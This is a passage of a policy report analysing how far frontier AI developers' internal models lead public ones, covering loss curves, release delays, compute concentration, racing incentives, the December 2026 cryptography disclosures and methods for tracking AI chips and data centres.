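The third possibility is that the test exaggerates the change. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right. The test used the same text for every model, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would affect them all similarly, and chance alone seems unlikely to produce a steady fall across several models.

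A more specific concern is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and GPT-4o used another with a larger vocabulary. If the new tokens contain 5% more text on average, a model that predicts text equally well will have a 5% higher loss per token, because it has to predict more text at each step. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.861 on the old scale, a clear improvement on GPT-4. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the curve understates its progress before 2026 and makes the later break look sharper. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain why loss fell from about 0.9 to 0.761 in 2026.

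The test also consists entirely of code. Raschka says some of the gains from pretraining may come from working out how much code to include in the training data. A model trained on more code would probably do better on this test than on text in general.

Capability indexes don't show a break of the same size. METR's researchers suggested a reason in a short research note of December 5, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts existing text without first reasoning about it, so it can't capture differences in how well models use additional output tokens. Those differences may explain why loss broke from its trend while the ECI and another index, the MCI, did not. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

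The fall in loss looks real, and catching up probably accounts for much of it. A rate of 0.156 a year is therefore reasonable for converting a gap in loss into time in November 2026, but risky for forecasting. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. An internal model would reach 0.70 in about February 2027 at 0.156 a year, or in about September 2027 at the average rate since GPT-4.

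### Explanations for Anthropic's faster progress

METR also found that Anthropic's AECI scores were rising faster than before, and the cause is just as disputed. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic did so in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic may have had its speed-up from large-scale RL later than OpenAI, so AI agents helping with research aren't needed to explain it.

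Epoch AI's public scores are consistent with the timing. Anthropic's best score rose by 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or 14 points a year. It rose another 12.5 points by the release of Fable 5 in June 2026, or 23 points a year. The second rate is uncertain because the margins of error are about three points on each side. It also depends on a single model that was larger than its predecessors.

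dprkay prefers a combination of a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and a moderate speed-up of about 1.6 or 1.7 times after that. METR's assessment argues against a jump with no lasting change in pace. It also says that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although dprkay isn't sure whether METR meant to rule out a one-off increase in compute as well.

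This disagreement has little effect on the estimate of Anthropic's lead. Whatever caused the faster pace, the rate in 2026 was between about 23 and 35 points a year, which puts the internal model 2.4 to 3.6 months ahead. The cause matters much more for predicting whether a three-month lead will still equal seven points in 2027.

### The delay between training and release

After pretraining, a developer still has to do the RL training, test the model for dangerous capabilities and unwanted behaviour, build safeguards against misuse, and arrange enough chips to serve customers. Some of this work makes the model more capable. Anthropic's August internal model and Fable 5.2 have almost the same pretraining loss, but Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher on the AECI. If both came from the same pretraining run, then at METR's rate of 29 points a year, about half of the three months between them went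 into improving the model's capabilities.

For OpenAI, the best public clue to the time between pretraining and release is the date of the latest information in a model's training data. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, and the model was publicly available by September. Those five months or so include any remaining pretraining, so they are a rough upper limit, and the actual time was probably shorter.

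METR's chart of Anthropic's models includes two unreleased versions that share their dates with public models. dprkay thinks these are different checkpoints, or saved versions, from the same pretraining runs as the public models. They differ from the public models by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress. A company may therefore have several unreleased models that are not all far ahead of its public ones.

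Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Both models have a loss of 0.250, and a commenter in Lifland's thread concludes that Mythos Preview came from the same pretraining run as Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5. If so, Anthropic and its partners were using a model from that run at least two months before the public could.

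Some restrictions remain after release. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through programmes for trusted users, with safeguards that allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. In those fields, the company may still be able to observe much more of what the model can do than an ordinary customer can. A government evaluator with access to Mythos would also be much better placed than the public to assess those capabilities.

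Developers partly choose these delays. Competition pushes them to release early, while concerns about misuse push them to wait. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If it releases its November model in the meantime, the gap will shrink, because the public will get a newer model while Anthropic's internal models stop improving, at least through pretraining.

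### How much of the lead comes from compute

An internal model is ahead of public ones mainly because its developer holds the weights and has not yet released the model. If Anthropic had published its November model on the day it was ready, there would have been no gap, even with the same chips and training run. A company with ten times the compute would also have no gap if it released every model immediately.

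The gap in points between unreleased and public models is the release delay multiplied by the rate of progress, so a delay of 2.9 months gives a gap of 6.9 points at 29 points a year, but only 3.4 at 14 points a year. More compute allows more experiments and larger runs, which raises the rate of progress and widens the gap for a given delay. But more compute could also narrow the gap by shortening the delay, because a developer short of chips might keep a large model internal if it couldn't serve millions of customers.

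A three-month lead is small in terms of training compute. With a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, it corresponds to a factor of 6^0.24, or about 1.5, so a rival that could already train a model as good as Fable 5.2 would need roughly 1.5 times as much compute to match the November model with the same methods. By contrast, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 9 to 15 months behind in the earlier calculations, without accounting for distillation.

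For a follower, the delays at both companies count. If a follower's public models are some months behind the leader's public models, then

lead between internal models = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Open models were about four months behind the leader on Epoch AI's index in May 2026. If the leader holds its models for three months before release and the open developer holds its models for one, the leader's actual lead is six months. If both wait three months, the lead is still four. With the same delays of three months and one, Chinese developers' average lag would be nine months instead of seven. Nobody outside these companies knows how long open developers wait, because none has published comparable figures for its unreleased models.

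A university or government that has no model of its own and relies on public access to leading models learns what those models can do two or three months after their developers do, even if it owns many chips.

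## Effects of the head start on research and competition

A university can usually tolerate seeing the best models two or three months late. Never being able to train models of that size, or examine their internals, is a larger handicap.

### Research outside the large companies

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, covers about 500 large clusters. Companies owned around 40% of the clusters' total computing power in 2019 and around 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities shrank. These shares are rough because the clusters account for only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power.

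*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) tested what academics can train on the chips they have. It found that four chips could reproduce Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. Pythia-1B was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the 6ND rule puts its training compute at about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-6 Astra is about half a million times as large.

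Public computing programmes help with medium-sized experiments. Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025 with British government funding, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. At full speed it could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, which would let a university repeat Patel and Han's comparison of data and model recipes at 100,000 times the original scale. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take seven months at full speed with no other users, and well over a year at realistic speeds. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026 had about 370 times Isambard-AI's computing power.

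Since 2024, the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource has offered researchers computing time and model access from government laboratories and companies. It spreads these over hundreds of projects, so it raises the number of academics who can run experiments more than it raises the size of the largest experiments.

Reinforcement learning is especially hard to study outside the large AI companies. The experiments by Khatri and colleagues used as much computing as 46 chips running continuously for a year. Few university groups could check the results, let alone test a different method at the same scale.

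Access to a company's models lets outsiders measure what a model can do, but not test how changing its training data would affect it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their evidence comes from public models, although companies' internal models matter most for that question.

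Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would learn much more than the public, but it is unclear how much they could publish, given that Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment.

### Using AI to build better AI

A leading company can use an internal model to help develop its successor before anyone else has access to that model. The model can write code, design experiments and produce training data, and the company can run many copies of it on its spare chips.

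It is hard to measure how much AI tools speed up research. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

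Anthropic's proposed measurements include the share of research and development that AI performs. A large share doesn't necessarily mean a large speed-up. Suppose a project spends half its time on human work and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI takes over 80% of the human work and does it almost instantly, the project takes 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of the original time, so it goes about 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI did all the human work, the project would go no more than twice as fast unless the company also had more chips or needed fewer experiments.

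Another way to estimate how much AI researchers have contributed is to look at how fast models have improved. Anthropic's best models improved about twice as fast in 2026 as the best public models had since late 2024. This speedup is a rough upper limit on what AI researchers could have contributed, because large-scale RL and a jump in model size might explain much of it. It also measures only what has already happened, and improvements in an internal model can take months to appear in the next one.

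### Whether a lead compounds

If better models speed up research, a company with better models should pull further ahead. But followers also learn from the leader, which tends to narrow the gap. A simple calculation shows how the two effects compare.

Suppose a developer's research speed doubles each time its internal models improve by as much as they now do in a year. A leader that is three months ahead works 2^(3/12), or 1.19, times as fast as its follower. In a year it makes 14.3 months of progress to the follower's 12, which adds 2.3 months to the lead. If the follower recovers half of the original lead, or 1.5 months, each year through hiring, leaks and imitation, the lead still grows, and it grows faster as it gets longer.

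If research speed doubles only after two years of improvement, the leader works 1.09 times as fast and gains 1.1 months a year, but it still loses 1.5 months a year, so its lead shrinks. These figures are invented. With plausible values the lead could either grow or shrink, and nobody has measured the rate of gain or the rate of loss well.

A head start is more likely to compound if the leading company also has more compute. AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, so a company with little compute gets less out of an equally good model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with more post-training. If they are right, a company could open up a large lead using models it already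 has and plenty of RL, without a larger pretraining run.

The main counterargument is that ideas are hard to contain. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies are based, generally doesn't let employers stop staff from joining a competitor. A researcher who changes jobs leaves the cluster behind but remembers which experiments failed. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company that keeps discovering better methods without using them accumulates knowledge that others could obtain through a leak or theft. A rival with enough chips could then make several months of progress at once.

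Capability scores give some evidence of which effect has been stronger. The table shows how long it took, after the release of each of three leading American models, for a Chinese model to come within two points of its score and then to overtake it. The scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers the period to December 2025, except for the Kimi K2.5 score, which was given earlier.

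| American model | Released | Months until within two points | Months until overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 14 | 18 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 5 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 3 | 9 |

Two points is less than the margin of error for most of these models, so the last column is a useful check on the one before it. In both columns, followers caught up sooner after the reasoning models than after GPT-4. Epoch AI also found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before. If the leaders had kept the cause of that speed-up to themselves, followers should have taken longer to catch up, but they took less time.

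This is evidence against strong compounding up to 2025, when AI did a smaller share of AI research, but it is weaker evidence about 2027. A company that automates much of its research will have its fastest growth before the resulting models reach the public, so the change would appear late in these scores.

### Secrecy and racing

Companies have good commercial reasons to hide how fast they are improving. According to 机器之心, the leading laboratories treated their loss curves as some of their most sensitive information, because the curves reflect the quality of a company's data, model design and algorithms. A rival that sees a sudden break in a curve can infer that the company has found a new method and roughly when, though not what the method is. Knowing that there is a method to find makes searching for it less risky. Compute figures could similarly reveal which kind of training a company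 is prioritizing.

Pachocki considered shared safety measures urgent enough to justify publishing OpenAI's curve, even though doing so would hurt the company competitively. Mowshowitz writes that METR confirmed this harm was real. Competition was also Anthropic's reason for the redactions to METR's assessment.

Part of the disadvantage of publishing comes from going first. When OpenAI published its curve, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked it for sharing more than Anthropic had. Anthropic released its own curve 12 days later, and Kaplan described this as responding in kind. Each company had then given up some secrecy but could see the other's curve, while developers that published nothing could see both.

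*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known model in which, counterintuitively, rivals who know more about each other race more recklessly. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

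Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by cutting its own to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower stops trying to overtake when the two are equal, which gives the leader's safety level:

s = Δ / e

Two teams that know they are almost level will therefore take almost no precautions. When e is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, teams that know neither capability each choose a safety level of 1/2, because cutting safety further would not raise their chance of winning enough to justify the added risk. If the teams know both capabilities, the gap between them averages 1/3, and so does the safety level. The chance of disaster is then 67%, compared with 50% when the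 teams know neither capability.

The model assumes that one winner takes everything, that nobody holds mistaken beliefs and that teams can't make agreements. Mistaken beliefs can make a race worse. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its forces before satellite photographs showed that the Soviet lead didn't exist. Agreements also need information, since a company that promises to slow down will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Pachocki and Kaplan both published their figures to support shared limits. If no limits follow, the model suggests that two companies with similar internal AI systems have given each other a reason to hurry by publishing those figures.

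### Early access for chosen organisations

Companies can give selected organisations access to a model without releasing it to everyone. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in important software. Its partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, as did AISI. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and the partners were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned.

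OpenAI took a similar approach in September. It announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The security argument for a head start is strong. A model that finds a flaw in an operating system is much less dangerous if the system's maintainers can fix the flaw before attackers get the model. Two months is enough time to repair many flaws, though installing the repairs everywhere takes longer.

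The competitive effects are less even. Google, which develops its own leading models, could see through Glasswing what a rival's best model could do before most of the world could. A small software company outside the programme had to wait, and its customers had to hope that someone else had checked the code it relied on. The developer decides who joins, and the organisations with the most widely used software are usually already large.

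### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

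Outsiders could check some of this work. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so the researchers can share the code for anyone to confirm that it recovers keys. The AES result speeds up an attack that is still impractical, so nobody can confirm it just by running the attack. A machine-checked proof helps, but a human expert often still has to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly.

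The findings announced on December 5 were more serious, and the companies disclosed much less about them. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that each company's researchers had independently discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, while they were testing unreleased models. The flaws don't affect the American post-quantum standards, the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

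The companies' researchers knew first, then the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Such a finding is more useful to an organisation with a large cluster, which may be able to turn it into a working attack.

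The NSA then briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technical officer, confirmed to the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. The public got its first official hint on December 2, when the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

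If the talks began in the summer, officials knew that something was coming between ten weeks and five and a half months before the public did. The early talks may have been about general progress, so their timing doesn't show when the weaknesses became known.

In mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had already instructed the company's researchers to stop applying its AI to any mathematics that might yield a way to break cryptography, according to a report from The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

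Accounts conflict on what the NSA asked for. The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei also reports a request for a pause, but attributes it to the Trump administration and says it is unclear whether every company complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since disputed the reports that it asked for a pause. Some kind of request is likely, since two outlets reported much the same thing, but its exact terms are uncertain.

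There is a reasonable case for a pause. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to make progress of its own. A pause would leave fewer half-finished attacks on company servers for thieves to take. The companies argued in their statement that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The strength of their argument depends on how far behind the adversaries are. If a rival would find the same weakness a month later, a pause mostly delays defenders, but if the rival is years behind, theft is the larger danger.

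Secrecy also prevents other cryptographers from looking for related weaknesses, judging how quickly the attacks will improve, or checking the assurance that there is no immediate threat. For now, they have to rely on the two companies and a few government agencies.

### The United States, China and other governments

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the paper's dataset in March 2025 and China had about 15%. The gap between the largest individual sites is wider. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the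 same work.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year and budgets stay constant, a fivefold advantage gives a lead of about 11 months, and the fourteenfold difference between the two sites gives about 18. The actual lag of Chinese models has averaged seven months. The comparison of sites probably exaggerates the difference between developers, because a company can spread its work over several data centres. Imitation also shortens the lag.

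A seven-month lag would matter a great deal for the cryptographic weaknesses. If American models found them in autumn 2026, Chinese models might be able to do so by late spring or early summer 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier, so they would finish only just in time. Many other organisations will take longer. Information that has to stay secret for years is already at risk, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack works.

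The US government has an advantage over other governments because the leading companies are within its jurisdiction and it has people who can judge what they report, not because it owns the largest clusters. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. The NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. According to the New York Times report that Faisal summarises, the NSA has also spent recent months running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards.

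Britain shows how much a government can learn with far less compute. AISI tests public models with large token budgets and sometimes gets access to restricted ones, and Britain received a briefing on the cryptographic findings through its intelligence ties. These arrangements depend on the goodwill of foreign companies and an ally. They work best for questions Britain knows to ask, and a company could discover something important in a field that no evaluator is examining.

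A government with neither its own experts nor such ties has to rely on public announcements. In December 2026, it could learn from them that some algorithms in use were weaker than previously thought and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. That justified starting to replace its encryption, but the government couldn't tell from the announcements which systems were most exposed.

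## How outsiders can track chips, data centres and workloads

A government with no access to unreleased models can still try to find out who has enough chips to train them. Outsiders can track a company's chips, buildings and electricity use, sometimes without its cooperation. They can then estimate how large a training run the company could do and, with more access, whether it is doing one. They can't tell from this information how good the resulting model is.

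### Why compute is easier to watch than other inputs

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the reason to govern compute rather than data, algorithms or finished models is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because a large training run needs a big building and a lot of power. It is excludable because whoever controls a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a leaked dataset. It is quantifiable because people can count chips and measure their speed. Advanced chips also come from very few suppliers, so an observer only has to start counting in a few places.

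In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI themselves. Most of their examples involved assessing products already in use, such as regularly testing face recognition systems for bias, but they also suggested tracking who controls computing resources and the means to produce them. They wanted governments to do much of this work in-house so that officials would gain technical skills and depend less on outside groups. If governments didn't do this, they expected the gap between what companies and governments know to widen, and private organisations to supply the missing measurements. By 2026, many of the public figures on who owns AI chips came from Epoch AI, a private research group.

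Whittlestone and Clark didn't want governments to seek more access to a company's information than an ordinary customer has. A government that followed that rule in 2026 would usually see a new model two or three months after its developer did. By tracking compute, it could at least learn in advance that a developer was able to train a larger model.

### How many chips and sites a large run needs

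Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which several laws impose duties. If the company allowed 90 days, it would need about 32,000 chips. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 3,200.

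*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of proposed AI treaties, puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW). It cites a 2023 estimate that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If the count changes steadily with size, there are about five times as many sites each time the minimum power falls tenfold. The last column of the table applies that pattern to the middle of each range.

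| Size of a 90-day run (FLOP) | Chips | Power | Sites large enough in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW | about 300 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 MW | about 1,500 |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 MW | about 7,600 |

Companies have built many large data centres since 2023, so the current numbers are higher. Most of the sites in the estimate probably didn't hold AI chips, so an observer would have to rule them out. A government agency could study a few hundred sites one by one, but it would need some other way to narrow a list of several thousand.

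### Chip production and sales

A few companies handle key steps in making AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. An observer who knows how much these companies produce can estimate how many AI chips exist, then use sales records and company accounts to infer who owns them.

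Epoch AI has used public information to trace who owns frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it counted 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

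A million chips is a small share of the total, but at the speed in the example it would be enough for about 31 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, each lasting 90 days. The missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, so far fewer such runs could take place undetected.

Sales records also name the buyer, who may not be the final user. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from CNAS, another Washington think tank, cites reports by six news outlets that smugglers moved between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024. Such a wide range shows that outsiders can't measure the trade well. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing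 2,400 H100s.

Ansari rates methods of tracking and control on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. Analysts can already search customs data for suspicious trade routes. A registry that follows each chip from factory to destruction is near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

### Checking where chips are

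The leading proposal for checking a chip's location after its sale relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server were in Singapore, this reply would show that the chip was not in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away.

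A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or nearby on a slow network. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, often by an indirect route, so each unexplained millisecond in the round trip adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how measurements from several servers narrow down where the chip could be.

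*GeoFINDR* (2025) compares methods of this kind for locating machines in cloud data centres. An early method had a median error of 166 kilometres, and 90% of its errors were below 626 kilometres. GeoFINDR's own method, which uses many servers close to the machine's supposed location, had an average error of about 23 kilometres. None of these tests used AI chips. An error of 100 kilometres hardly matters for distinguishing Singapore from Beijing, but it could put a chip on the wrong side of a nearby border.

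Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The US government has reportedly hidden tracking devices in some shipments to catch smugglers. I-Connect007, a trade publication, reports that five people in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. Dell said it was unaware of any such government effort, and Nvidia said it doesn't put secret tracking devices in its products. A tracker in the packaging can show where a shipment went, but not where the chips are a year later.

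Estimates of the cost of verifying chips' locations differ. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says a system that needs only a software change would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research in which fewer than 500 servers gave good accuracy worldwide. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The $1 million estimate covers the network of servers and its upkeep, but a regulator also has to follow up suspicious results.

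CSET considers delay measurements, with physical inspections to investigate leads, the most robust and practical combination. It expects the system to help investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but says the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. One weakness is that a chip normally proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key, and they propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

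Location checks for AI chips exist as prototypes and early products. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a successful rudimentary test on H100s and says Nvidia is developing its own version, which would measure delays to servers that Nvidia runs. CSET would prefer an independent organisation to run the servers, because a company that sells chips has a conflict of interest when it reports where they went. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

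Even a perfect location system could not show who is using a chip or what they are running on it. A chip can sit in an approved data centre in Malaysia while a customer in another country rents it over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location tracking doesn't match how companies build, deploy and move chips.

### The Chip Security Act

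The main US proposal to require location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted the chips. The department could choose delay measurements or accept periodic audits at the buyer's site.

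Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise, so a dishonest buyer could have time to prepare. The department could easily fix this by writing rules that require audits at short notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm Foster's account. The prototype and Nvidia's own development work suggest that Foster is right about the basic technology, but they don't show how well it would work against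 a determined smuggler.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By December 8 the House text included all three measures. They were not yet law, but Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*).

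The bill covers exported chips. It would help the US government find out whether chips had reached China, but the government would learn nothing new about the American companies that train the most capable models, because most of their chips never leave the country.

### Finding data centres from outside

Epoch AI compiles its catalogue of large AI data centres by looking for candidate sites in public sources and earlier research, then confirming the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the catalogued sites hold about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. That is well below the 78% that Epoch AI traced to owners, partly because the catalogue covers only sites large and visible enough to verify. It is often easier to find out which company owns a chip than which building it is in.

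The most useful feature in a satellite image is the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so the cooling system indicates how much power the site can use, and the power limits the number of chips. A site with 10,000 H100s fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers. A small building with a large array of towers stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

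Smaller data centres look more ordinary. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same type of air-cooled chiller as a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its test but missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

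Estimating computing power from electrical power introduces further error. An image doesn't show which chips are inside or whether the owner has installed all of them. Some chips need more energy than others for the same work, so two sites with the same power supply can have very different computing power. A permit may also describe the building as planned rather than as it is now. Estimates are likely to be best for large sites that several independent sources describe, and Epoch AI has concentrated on those.

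Electricity records are another way to find data centres, if the power company cooperates. A cluster in heavy use draws roughly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings draw much less at night. Factories, refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines also have flat demand. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW, so a flat demand of 10 MW is not unusual.

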